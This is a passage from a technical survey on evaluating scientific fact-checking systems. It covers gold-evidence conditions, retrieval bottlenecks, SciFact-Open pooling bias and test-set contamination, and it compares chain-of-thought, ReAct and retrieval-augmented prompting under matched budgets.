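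Besides removing the need to search, the gold abstracts prevent false alarms on claims that have no evidence. These make up a third of the test claims, and the system receives no abstract for them in this condition.

The remaining 20.1 points, from 79.9 to a perfect score, are lost to labeling errors. Wadden and colleagues concluded that the three stages contribute about equally, at roughly 20 points each. But the labeling figure assumes that the other two stages already work perfectly. Correcting only the labels of the sentences that the original system returned would raise its score by 6.6 points, from 39.5 to 46.1. A system with a weak search engine would therefore gain little from a better reasoner.

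The shares for retrieval and sentence selection differ by 2.6 points, less than the standard deviation of any of the four scores, so they don't show which is the bigger problem. On the abstract-level score, the same calculation attributes about 21 points to retrieval and about 16 to selection.

How much accuracy is lost to retrieval also depends on the search engine. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on four datasets and found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. They call retrieval the main bottleneck. However, their language models used a word-matching search that returned only 21% of SciFact's evidence abstracts in its top five results. VeriSci's search also matched words, but it returned about 70% of the evidence abstracts in its top three, an estimate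 based on how much recall the system lost without gold abstracts. With better search, the gap that Usmanova and colleagues measured might have been much smaller.

### EntailmentBank's three tasks

EntailmentBank includes three of the four conditions. Dalvi and colleagues trained one language model to write trees under the first condition and another under the second, then reused the second model for the third.

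| Task | Facts in the input | Leaves (F1) | Steps (F1) | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly those in the gold tree | 99.0 | 51.5 | 35.3% |
| 2 | The same, plus distractors, 30 in all | 89.1 | 41.4 | 25.6% |
| 3 | 25 retrieved from the full corpus | 39.9 | 7.4 | 2.9% |

Adding distractors lowers the score by 9.7 points. Replacing the prepared input with a search lowers it by another 22.7 and leaves only about 10 perfect trees out of 340. The likely cause is the retriever, which found 66.1% of the needed facts on average. A tree is perfect only if every fact is right, so a few missing facts make many trees imperfect. If the retriever found each fact independently with a probability of 0.661, it would find both facts of a two-fact tree 44% of the time (0.661²). For a tree of average size, with about 4.4 starting facts, it would find them all 16% of the time.

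That is a large loss, but it probably doesn't explain all of the fall. If missing facts were the only new problem in Task 3, and every tree that was perfect in Task 2 had two facts, 44% of those trees would still be perfect, or 11.2% of all trees. If they were all of average size, 4.1% of all trees would still be perfect. The expected figure is probably closer to 11.2%, because the model's perfect trees are mostly short, but the actual result was 2.9%. The estimate is rough, since a retriever that finds one of a tree's facts may be more likely to find the others. That would leave more complete sets of facts and raise the expected figure further above 2.9%.

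Dalvi and colleagues' description of the task suggests three other causes. The first is that some trees need facts about the situation in the question, such as "A ball rolls down a hill". These facts aren't in the corpus, so a system has to derive them from the question. The baseline doesn't do this and therefore can't get those trees right even with a perfect retriever.

The second is that the scoring accepts only the gold tree, although a full corpus offers many more ways to explain the same answer than 30 sentences do. Dalvi and colleagues made alternative trees less likely by removing sentences similar to the gold facts for each question, but they acknowledge that this isn't foolproof.

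The Task 3 model was trained only on inputs that contained every needed fact, so some of its errors may come from a lack of training on incomplete inputs.

An evaluator could separate these causes by running one more condition that adds any missing gold facts to the 25 retrieved sentences. Any improvement would then be due to the added facts alone.

### SciFact-Open and the larger literature

A collection of 5,183 abstracts is tiny compared with the literature a real tool would search. *SCIFACT-OPEN* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to 500,000, keeping the original abstracts and adding others sampled at random from about 6.5 million articles in medicine and biology. It reused 279 of the 300 SciFact test claims.

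Annotators could not label all 140 million pairs of claim and abstract, so they labeled a subset chosen by pooling, a method from research on search engines. A search engine retrieved 50 abstracts for each claim, and four existing verification systems evaluated them. Annotators then read the 250 pairs that each system scored with the highest confidence, which came to 732 pairs without duplicates. Of these, 251 contained evidence, in addition to the 209 already known. Unread pairs count as having no evidence.

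| System | F1 on SciFact | F1 on SciFact-Open | F1 if its own picks had not been in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 68.2 | 36.4 | 30.5 |
| ParagraphJoint | 69.1 | 50.3 | 42.3 |
| MultiVerS | 72.5 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| MultiVerS, fewer irrelevant examples in training | 67.6 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| ARSJoint | 71.2 | not in the pool | 41.4 |

The four pooled systems lost between 16 and 32 points, and even these scores are inflated. Each system helped choose which pairs the annotators read, which biases the answer key in its favor. The last column removes this advantage, which lowers the scores of three of the four by about 15%. ARSJoint became available too late for the pool, so a fair comparison is between its 41.4 and the scores of 42.3 and 43.7, not 50.3.

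Any language model tested on SciFact-Open today has the same disadvantage as ARSJoint, because any evidence it finds that the four older systems missed counts as an error. Wadden and colleagues estimated how much the pool missed by checking how many of the 209 known pairs it would have recovered. It would have recovered 171 (82%), so the answer key may lack about a fifth of the evidence.

Much of the fall in scores comes from the verifiers rather than the search. On SciFact-Open, VerT5erini still found 67% of the evidence, although only 25% of what it returned was correct. MultiVerS kept its precision at 74%, but its recall fell from 71% to 41%. Both systems received candidates from the same search engine, so the search must have delivered at least the 67% that VerT5erini found, and MultiVerS rejected much of it. Training probably explains the difference, because MultiVerS was trained on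 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one, which made it more selective, while VerT5erini was trained on no irrelevant abstracts.

A larger corpus also makes the labels harder to assign. No claim in the original SciFact has both supporting and refuting evidence, but in SciFact-Open, 16 of the 81 claims with at least two pieces of evidence do. For example, most of the evidence refutes the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract reports a lower risk of thyroid cancer. Annotators compared the scope of claim and evidence in 206 pairs and found a mismatch in 44%. When a system mislabels these pairs, the error may not come from its search.

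### When the model already knows the answer

Evaluators use two kinds of control without documents, and they detect different problems.

One test is to train a model on claims and labels alone, which detects cues in the wording. SciFact seems to have few such cues. The claim-only model from 2020 scored 44.5%, and no model trained on claims alone reached 47% in the tests by Usmanova and colleagues. The problem is much worse in ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. Models given only its claims reached about 62%, beating Llama 3.1 models that also had retrieved evidence.

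The other control gives a large language model only the claim, with no training on the dataset. This mainly detects memorization, and a benchmark can pass the first control but fail this one. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that on three general fact-checking datasets, every model it tested beat chance from the claim alone. Adding gold evidence raised accuracy by at most 20 points.

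Wadden and colleagues also ran a less common control, in which a model saw the evidence but not the claim. It labeled 53.3% of pairs correctly, about 12 points better than always answering "supports". They considered this poor performance, but it is surprising that the evidence alone helps predict the label at all. This may be because gold sentences usually state a finding, while the sentences supplied for claims without evidence often don't. If so, the gold-evidence condition makes the "neither" label somewhat too easy to predict, even when no field is empty.

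Subtracting the score without documents from the score with them doesn't fully remove the effect of memory, because evidence can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) describes models that gave verdicts on many claims before seeing any evidence. When they read passages that misinformation had misrepresented, they accepted more of the false claims. The gap between the two scores is therefore a net figure, and evaluators should report how many answers the evidence corrected and how many it made wrong.

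Another check is to score citations separately from answers. In *SciLENS* (2026), which tests systems that search for evidence, GPT-5 scored 82.2 for correct answers on SciFact but 50.0 for citations. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 86.1 and 40.3, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 69.7 and 67.1. Gemini had the lowest answer score of the three but the highest citation score. This is consistent with the other two relying more on memory, although they may instead have used what they read and cited it poorly.

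Another option is to remove the memory from the model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on anonymized text. Without the passages, one with 3 billion parameters answered 1.9% of the questions in a standard reading test, while an ordinary version answered 39.7%. This approach isolates the use of evidence, but it may remove background knowledge that scientific questions require. A model that doesn't know that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly will fail on the rapamycin claim even if it reasons well.

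### Leaked test sets

A control without documents can't show whether a model is using legitimate knowledge, such as the fact that rapamycin extends a fly's life, or is contaminated because it has seen the SciFact label for that claim.

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) lists several cases of contamination in other benchmarks. The web text used to train T5, the model on which Dalvi and colleagues built their tree writer, included test sets that a crawler had copied from the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark were in the training data of one of its models, and it stopped evaluating that model on BIG-bench.

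One test for contamination is to hide part of an item, such as a keyword or an answer option, and ask the model to fill it in. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model that can supply the exact missing text has probably seen the item. SciFact is fairly well suited to this test because annotators wrote its claims in their own words, so the exact wording should be rare elsewhere. A failed guess does little to rule out contamination, since a model may have learned the label without memorizing the text.

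Contamination can make a method look less useful than it is. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) points out that a model that has memorized an answer can give it without reasoning, which narrows the gap between direct answering and chain-of-thought. The same applies to retrieval, since documents can't improve an answer that was already right. A small gain on an old public benchmark may therefore mean that the method is weak or that the model had seen the test.

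New material avoids the problem for a while. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) recommends problems whose answers the designer planted, altered versions of known problems, and problems from very recent papers. On SciFact, an evaluator could test whether a model is relying on memory by reversing the finding in an abstract and checking whether the model still gives the original label, which is now wrong.

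### What screening does to the questions that remain

Another common remedy is to remove every question that a model answers correctly without documents, but this creates a selection effect.

Suppose a benchmark has 900 claims, with the three labels equally common. A model always answers 300 correctly and picks labels at random for the other 600, getting 200 of them right by chance. Screening removes the 500 correctly answered claims and leaves 400, on which the model's recorded accuracy is zero. If the evaluator then adds useless text to the prompt and the model picks labels at random again, it has a one-in-three chance on each remaining claim and will get about 133 right. The useless text will therefore seem to have raised accuracy from 0% to 33%.

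The fix is to rerun the remaining claims without documents, sample new answers, and use that score as the baseline. Screening the claims with one model and testing another also helps, although models trained on similar text tend to have learned the same facts.

Screening also concentrates labeling errors. If the official label is wrong, a model's correct answer is counted as a failure, and the claim stays in. This matters for SciFact, where two experts disagree on about one pair in six.

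Some of EntailmentBank's questions come from the challenge set of ARC. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this set as 2,590 questions meant to defeat retrieval-based methods. A simple retriever that does badly on them might do better on ordinary science questions.

### SciReas: supplying the knowledge

Newer designs are meant to separate knowledge from reasoning from the start. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, combined parts of ten science benchmarks into SciReas, a suite of 15,567 questions. Some questions need little more than recall. In one, the model has to find the molecule with a certain symmetry and can check the options one by one. Others need a chain of steps. To solve one, the model has to balance the equation for the decomposition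 of potassium chlorate, calculate the oxygen released by 49 grams of it, and identify a metal as aluminum from a description.

To isolate questions that need such chains, Li and colleagues ran two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, at low and high reasoning effort. They kept the 1,260 questions that at least one of the models got wrong at low effort and right at high effort, and called this subset SciReas-Pro. They argue that a model has the same knowledge at both settings, so a question it solves only with more effort must require more reasoning.

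Some questions must have passed this screening by luck. But luck can't explain the whole result, because the gap between high and low effort also widened for models that weren't used to choose the subset. It grew from 3.0 points on SciReas to 12.2 on SciReas-Pro for GPT-5, and from 0.35 to 2.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The much smaller increase for Gemini may mean that the subset partly reflects what is difficult for OpenAI's models.

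Li and colleagues also tested knowledge directly, with a method they call KRUX. They had a model extract the general facts from the written reasoning of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, leaving out anything specific to the question, and then put those facts in a weaker model's prompt. In a manual check of 300 sets of facts, none contained any part of the answer.

The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, fit the same layout as VeriSci's. The weaker model is Qwen2.5-7B, and the second row shows the same model after training on written solutions to math problems, which taught it to reason at length but did not teach it any science.

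| | Facts from its own reasoning | Facts from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| **After reasoning training** | 39.5% | 53.5% |

For this small model, the better facts add 13 to 14 points and the reasoning training adds 5 to 6. These gains hardly depend on which change is made first, unlike in VeriSci's case.

But the original model may already have contained those facts. Li and colleagues turned facts from the math-trained model's reasoning into quiz questions and found that the original model answered them about as accurately (82.5% against 81.5% on facts for another benchmark, MMLU-Pro). Even so, putting those facts in the original model's prompt raised its MMLU-Pro score from 59.0% to 63.7%. The math training seems to have made the model better at recalling facts it already contained.

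This finding weakens the argument behind SciReas-Pro. If longer reasoning helps a model recall facts, a question it solves only at high effort may have needed better recall rather than more steps of inference. Human reviewers attributed 90% of a sample of low-effort errors to insufficient reasoning, but a failure to recall a known fact could easily look the same.

KRUX has a similar limitation, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing the relevant facts is part of solving a problem, and much of that choice has already been made when the facts come from a strong model's solution. The 13 points therefore reflect both knowledge and guidance on where to look. Gold evidence has the same effect on claim verification, because it shows the model which sentence matters.

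*IsoSci* (2026) uses no hints and consists of 288 problems, arranged in pairs that share a logical structure but come from different sciences. If a model solves only one problem of a pair, it probably lacks the knowledge needed for the other. A single pair is weak evidence, though, because the two problems can still differ in wording or arithmetic.

### SciR: starting from a known answer

*SciR* (2026) takes the opposite route, generating the evidence from the answer. Each task begins as a formal object from which a program can calculate the correct answer, and the benchmark then turns that object into a set of documents written like scientific texts. There are three types of task:

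- **Deduction** starts from a tree of statements, much like an entailment tree, about pathways in developmental biology.
- **Induction** starts from a rule that the model has to infer from examples. The material is patterns of drug interactions from DrugBank, a public database.
- **Causal abduction**, which means reasoning back from effects to their likely causes, starts from a graph of causes and effects. It uses the Sachs network, a map of how certain proteins in a cell affect each other.

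The designers can make the inference harder without changing the text's difficulty, for instance by using a more complex formal object. They can also make the relevant information harder to extract while keeping the inference the same. The two kinds of difficulty can't be varied separately in SciFact and EntailmentBank, because their harder items tend to differ in several ways at once.

Both kinds of difficulty lowered the scores of all six models tested, and the effects compounded. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 mostly did better than ordinary ones when the inference was hard. The documents also lowered the scores of systems in which a language model translates the text into logic and a verified solver does the inference. The solver doesn't make logical mistakes, so those losses come from misreading the text. This setup reverses the gold-evidence condition by making the reasoning perfect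 and leaving the reading to the model.

SciR gives the cleanest separation of these designs, but it separates extraction from inference, not search from inference, because the model is given its documents and does not have to search for them. Generated documents may also lack the vague wording and conflicting results that made SciFact-Open hard. Memory remains a possible confound, since DrugBank and the Sachs network are public and a model may recognize the material. SciR therefore needs a control without documents as much as SciFact does. The published SciR dataset has 200 tasks at each main level but only 50 per level in the series that increases the difficulty step by step. With 50 tasks and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points, so a small dip between levels could easily be chance.

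## Setting up chain-of-thought, ReAct and retrieval augmentation for a fair comparison

Chain-of-thought has a model write more before it answers, and retrieval gives it documents to read. ReAct does both and also lets the model choose its own searches. If ReAct beats chain-of-thought, the cause could be the documents, the extra model calls or the loop of reasoning and searching. To separate these causes, an evaluator has to add conditions that include some of them but not others, and keep everything else equal.

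The rapamycin claim shows how each method works. The claim and the paper are real, but the model outputs below are made-up examples.

### Direct answering and chain-of-thought

For direct answering, the prompt contains the claim, the three possible labels and an instruction to give only the label. The model's answer may therefore be only a guess. Without documents, the task also differs from SciFact's, where the labels describe what one abstract shows. A model that has seen no evidence could reasonably answer "neither" and be marked wrong, so the prompt has to specify whether the model may rely on memory.

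Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting puts worked examples, called exemplars, before the question. Each has an input, a chain of thought and an output, and the model continues the pattern. Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them for most of their arithmetic benchmarks. The exemplars in their direct baseline gave the answer without a chain of thought.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also includes two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, and in the other it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as the direct baseline, so the gain doesn't seem to come from extra output or from having worked reasoning in the prompt. A fact-checking system that gives its verdict first and then justifies it therefore isn't using chain-of-thought. On single-step arithmetic problems, chain-of-thought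 helped very little or lowered the score. That is a reason to expect modest gains on SciFact, where most rationales are one sentence long, although one sentence can still require several inferences.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples from the prompt in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* and called the model twice. The first prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the reasoning, then adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" for the model to complete. This method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%.

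For the rapamycin claim, the model might write: "Rapamycin blocks a pathway that controls growth. Blocking it lengthens life in several animals, including fruit flies. A longer life suggests slower aging. The answer is supports." Every fact here comes from the model's memory, and an invented one would look just as convincing. The inference from longer life to slower aging is also debatable.

The phrase used to request the answer can affect measured accuracy more than chain-of-thought does. Kojima and colleagues tested two such phrases on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects answers in a format that the scoring didn't accept, and most of the 42-point gain probably came from fixing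 the format.

### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used 40 chains per question, with the temperature, which controls how random the output is, set high enough for the chains to differ. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of that time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 85.2% to 88.7% on the challenge set of ARC, one of the two sources of EntailmentBank's questions.

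The method needs a fixed set of possible answers. It suits the three SciFact labels but can't combine entailment trees directly, because two good trees rarely match word for word.

Voting over several chains makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model labels a claim correctly in 60% of its chains and gives the same wrong label in the rest. A vote over 21 independent chains will be right about 83% of the time, but if only 40% of the chains are correct, that falls to about 17%. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but lowers accuracy when most chains contain the same error about a finding.

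### Single-pass retrieval

Single-pass RAG takes four steps:

1. A program splits the corpus into passages and indexes them.
2. A retriever ranks the passages by how well they match the claim.
3. The program puts the best few, often between three and ten, into the prompt with the claim.
4. The model answers once.

The original system differed from this in two ways. Lewis and colleagues trained the answering model and the part of the retriever that encodes the question together, whereas most current systems leave the model unchanged and only alter its prompt. Their model also read each passage separately, and the system combined the results:

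P(answer | claim) ≈ Σ P(passage | claim) × P(answer | claim, passage)

Suppose the retriever gives the rapamycin abstract a weight of 0.7 and a distractor a weight of 0.3. If the model assigns "supports" a probability of 0.9 after reading the abstract and 0.2 after reading the distractor, the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. When the verdict is a single label, the model never compares the two passages directly in this design. Putting both in one prompt lets the model combine them, but the distractor can also interfere.

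Lewis and colleagues' system labeled 72.5% of claims correctly on FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia. The same kind of answering model trained without retrieval got 64.0%.

The two main types of retriever are sparse and dense. A sparse retriever such as BM25 matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. The rapamycin claim and its evidence sentence share only the word "rapamycin", because the sentence mentions *Drosophila* instead of fruit flies. The paper's title does contain "Fruit Fly", so even a small choice like whether to index titles could determine whether the search succeeds. A dense retriever converts the claim and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the claim's. It can match "fruit flies" to *Drosophila* only if it learned the connection in training.

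Dense retrieval can do worse than BM25 keyword search. *BEIR* (2021) compared retrievers on SciFact by the share of relevant abstracts in their top 100 results. BM25 found 90.8%, the dense retriever TAS-B found 89.1%, and DPR, the dense type that Lewis and colleagues used, found 72.7%. These are old systems, but the 18-point gap between BM25 and DPR is larger than the gains from many prompting methods. A report that doesn't name the retriever therefore leaves out one of its most important settings.

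In the rapamycin example, single-pass RAG might retrieve the right abstract and two distractors, and the model then answers "supports". If the search misses the right abstract, the model cannot search again. Even if the search finds it, the model can rely on a distractor instead.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the same prompt gives RAG with chain-of-thought. The model might write that the treated animals lived longer, that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly, and that the claim follows. The model now has a text to reason from, although it can still misread that text.

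### ReAct

In a ReAct run, the model writes a thought and an action, and a program carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the prompt. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a step limit. The program has to interrupt the model after each action, because the model may otherwise invent the observation.

Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or similar titles if the page didn't exist. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, and "finish" submitted the answer. The prompt had six handwritten example runs for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and the model could take up to seven and five steps, respectively. To use ReAct on SciFact, an evaluator would replace the Wikipedia search with a search over the dataset's 5,183 abstracts.

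| Step | Thought | Action | Observation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need a study of rapamycin and aging in fruit flies. | Search: rapamycin slows aging | Three abstracts about mice and yeast | The model answers "neither" too early |
| 2 | None of these used flies. Biologists often call fruit flies *Drosophila*. | Search: rapamycin *Drosophila* life span | The abstract with the evidence | The model repeats the first search |
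| 3 | Treated *Drosophila* lived longer, which supports the claim. | Finish: supports | | The model misreads the abstract, or stops before finding conflicting studies |

The loop adds a second search, which corrects the first. But this works only because the model had already learned that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly, the fact that VeriSci lacked. ReAct therefore depends on parametric knowledge, both to choose searches and to interpret the results.

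### The original ReAct results

Yao and colleagues ran their main comparison on PaLM-540B in 2022, so the scores below are dated. Neither test set is scientific, and many of the questions and claims concern people, films and places.

| Method | HotpotQA (exact match) | FEVER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting (direct answer) | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, vote over 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
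| Actions only, no thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Voting first, ReAct if fewer than half the chains agree | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct first, voting if it reaches the step limit | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Best trained system at the time | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct scored 4.6 points above chain-of-thought on FEVER but 2.0 points below it on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA gap is too small to interpret, because ReAct with the same model scored 29.4 on a random subset of 500 questions, which also differs by 2.0 points from its score in the table.

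Voting was a stronger baseline, beating ReAct by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and coming within half a point of it on FEVER without reading any documents. Combinations of voting and ReAct scored highest on both benchmarks, which suggests that memory and search corrected different errors. These combinations matched 21-chain voting with only three to five chains, though they also needed ReAct runs.

The researchers then read 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method and sorted them by cause:

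| Cause of the wrong answer | Chain-of-thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning, including repeated steps | 16% | 47% |
| Search returned nothing useful | Not applicable | 23% |
| Answer right, but worded differently from the label | 28% | 29% |

This is the main evidence for the common view that ReAct reduces hallucination (invented content). But chain-of-thought prompts included no documents in this experiment, so the model mostly had to answer from memory or make something up. A single search might have prevented many of the same inventions, but the experiment didn't test this because none of the prompted baselines retrieved once and then reasoned.

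The last row also shows that exact matching can substantially understate accuracy. If these samples are typical, it rejected a correct answer on about a fifth of all questions, and the true accuracy of both methods was close to 49%. SciFact's fixed labels largely avoid this problem.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questioned whether ReAct's gains come from alternating thoughts with actions. In tests on planning tasks, including a text game set in a household, it attributed performance to how closely the exemplars resembled the test problem. The finding may not carry over to fact-checking, but it is a good reason to build every method's exemplars from the same claims. Yao and colleagues did this by writing ReAct runs and then deleting the thoughts, the actions or both to make their baselines.

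### Matching documents, passages and budgets

Six conditions are enough to separate the main ingredients:

| Condition | Reads documents | Writes reasoning | Chooses its own searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | No | No | No |
| Chain-of-thought | No | Yes | No |
| RAG | Yes | No | No |
| RAG with chain-of-thought | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actions only | Yes | No | Yes |
| ReAct | Yes | Yes | Yes |

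The fairest baseline for ReAct is RAG with chain-of-thought, because the two differ only in the last column. The 2022 experiment included neither RAG setup. ReAct and direct answering differ in all three columns, so a gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

All conditions that read documents should use the same corpus and retriever. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gives search agents a fixed set of documents so that they can be compared fairly. It found that a stronger retriever made final answers more accurate and reduced the number of searches agents needed. A weak retriever may therefore exaggerate the benefit of ReAct, because ReAct can search again after a bad result and single-pass RAG can't.

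The number of passages each method retrieves is easy to overlook. If ReAct makes four searches and gets five abstracts each time, it retrieves up to 20 different abstracts. Comparing it with single-pass RAG on five abstracts measures the combined effect of the search loop and the extra abstracts. Also running single-pass RAG with 20 abstracts separates the two effects.

Even with the same passages, the costs differ, because the model usually rereads the whole prompt at every step. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the instructions and claim take 500 tokens and five abstracts take 1,500. Ignoring what the model writes, the five calls in a run with four searches read

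500 + 2,000 + 3,500 + 5,000 + 6,500 = 17,500 tokens

A single call with all 20 abstracts reads 6,500. The cost of one ReAct answer would also pay for eight single-pass answers with five abstracts each, and those answers could vote. If voting does equally well, the gain came from the budget and the loop is unnecessary. (Many providers charge less for text that a model rereads, so the difference in price may be smaller.)

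The extra cost of real systems is similar. On BRIGHT, which tests searches that require reasoning, the system in *AgenticRAG* (2026) used 52,300 tokens per query, compared with 20,400 for a single search. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its recall for the top-ranked result rose from 8.4% to 49.6%. The gain is too large to dismiss as a side effect of longer prompts, but the comparison doesn't show what a better single search could achieve for the same money. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) came closer to testing this by comparing an agent with a fixed pipeline that had its own improvements, such as a second model to reorder the results. The agent cost up to 3.6 times as much, and neither system was better in every case.

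Model calls and tokens are both worth counting. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven reasoning strategies on both measures, because which one matters depends on whether people pay a provider or run a model themselves.

Tran and Kiela (2026) show how much equalizing budgets can change a conclusion in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They compared one model reasoning alone with teams of models that split up a question, debated, or answered separately and let a judge pick the best answer. With the same number of reasoning tokens, the single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning.

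They offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose Y is the correct answer, C is the full text that a single model can see, and M is the messages that the team members pass on. M comes from C, so it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

This argument holds for an ideal reader, but real models can miss information in a long text, so splitting the work may still help them. It also applies only to ReAct's thoughts, which rework what is already in the prompt, and not to its searches, which bring in new text.

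Methods given the same token limit may not use the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela found that the visible reasoning of Gemini 2.5 models leveled off well below the requested limit. Multi-agent teams produced more reasoning under the same nominal limit because they made several calls. A report should therefore give the number of tokens each method used.

A fair comparison also requires similar effort on each method's prompts. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) started direct answering, chain-of-thought and ReAct from the same instruction, then used software to improve the instructions for each. On its SciTab test of 429 claims about tables in scientific papers, chain-of-thought with Qwen3-32B initially scored 66.4% and ReAct 61.5%. After optimization with the same software, they scored 68.8% and 66.2%. Optimizing only ReAct would have left almost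 no gap between them, while optimizing only chain-of-thought would have widened its lead to 7.3 points.

Relying on a single evaluation run is another weakness. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, notes that several well-known papers on multi-stage retrieval report gains from one run each.

### When the baseline already reasons

Chain-of-thought can be fairly compared with direct answering only if the direct answers contain no reasoning, but they often contain some. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. When they told 29 open models not to show any working under any circumstances, the models still gave long answers to about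 a third of math questions.

One study compared two kinds of direct answer as baselines for chain-of-thought. For a requested answer, the prompt asks for the answer alone. For a forced answer, the evaluator writes the beginning of the reply and cuts the model off after a few words. On a set of competition math problems, the most accurate model tested, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced answers.

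A simple model explains most of the difference. Let C be the accuracy with chain-of-thought, F the accuracy of forced answers and w the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers do as well as chain-of-thought and short ones as well as forced answers, then

requested accuracy ≈ wC + (1 − w)F

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w)(C − F)

Qwen4-Max gave long answers 79% of the time, so the predicted gain is 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The correction failed on HotpotQA, where many answers are long names and chain-of-thought added a median of only 0.7 points anyway. It may work better on SciFact, where a verdict is a single word, so a long reply stands out. But length is only a rough guide to reasoning, since 32% to 56% of the long replies on each of the other three benchmarks contained no reasoning step.

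The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Requested answers show what a user would gain by changing the prompt, while forced answers come closer to showing what written reasoning contributes. However, interrupting a reply can affect a model in other ways.

With reasoning models, an evaluator may no longer be able to force an answer without reasoning. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models from three leading developers reason by default and can't be run with reasoning switched off. An evaluator can still compare low and high reasoning effort, as Li and colleagues did to build SciReas-Pro. Because even the low setting includes some reasoning, this comparison measures the value of additional reasoning.

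Explicitly asking these models to reason adds little. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times. One prompt asked for a direct answer without any thinking, and another added "Think step by step."

| Reasoning model | Change in average accuracy with "Think step by step" |
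|---|---|
| o3-mini | +2.9 |
| o4-mini | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 |

The request made these models take 20% to 80% longer. The five models without built-in reasoning had larger average gains, from 4.4 to 13.5 points, but some of them answered less consistently. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 points. These results suggest that the request may be redundant when a model already reasons. They don't show that reasoning itself is useless, since the reasoning models probably reasoned under both prompts. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

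Worked examples in the prompt can lower a model's score. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, on GSM8K. It scored 83.8% when given only the question and 86.1% with "Let's think step by step", but no more than 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. A new method that scored 84% would therefore beat few-shot chain-of-thought by about 10 points but barely improve on the plain question. The step-by-step phrase helped Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, much more, raising its score from 67.3% to 81.4%.

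Pushkin and colleagues also show that answer extraction is still a problem. With one exemplar, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% when a program looked for the number after a row of hash signs, and 86.9% when they asked the model to restate its final answer.

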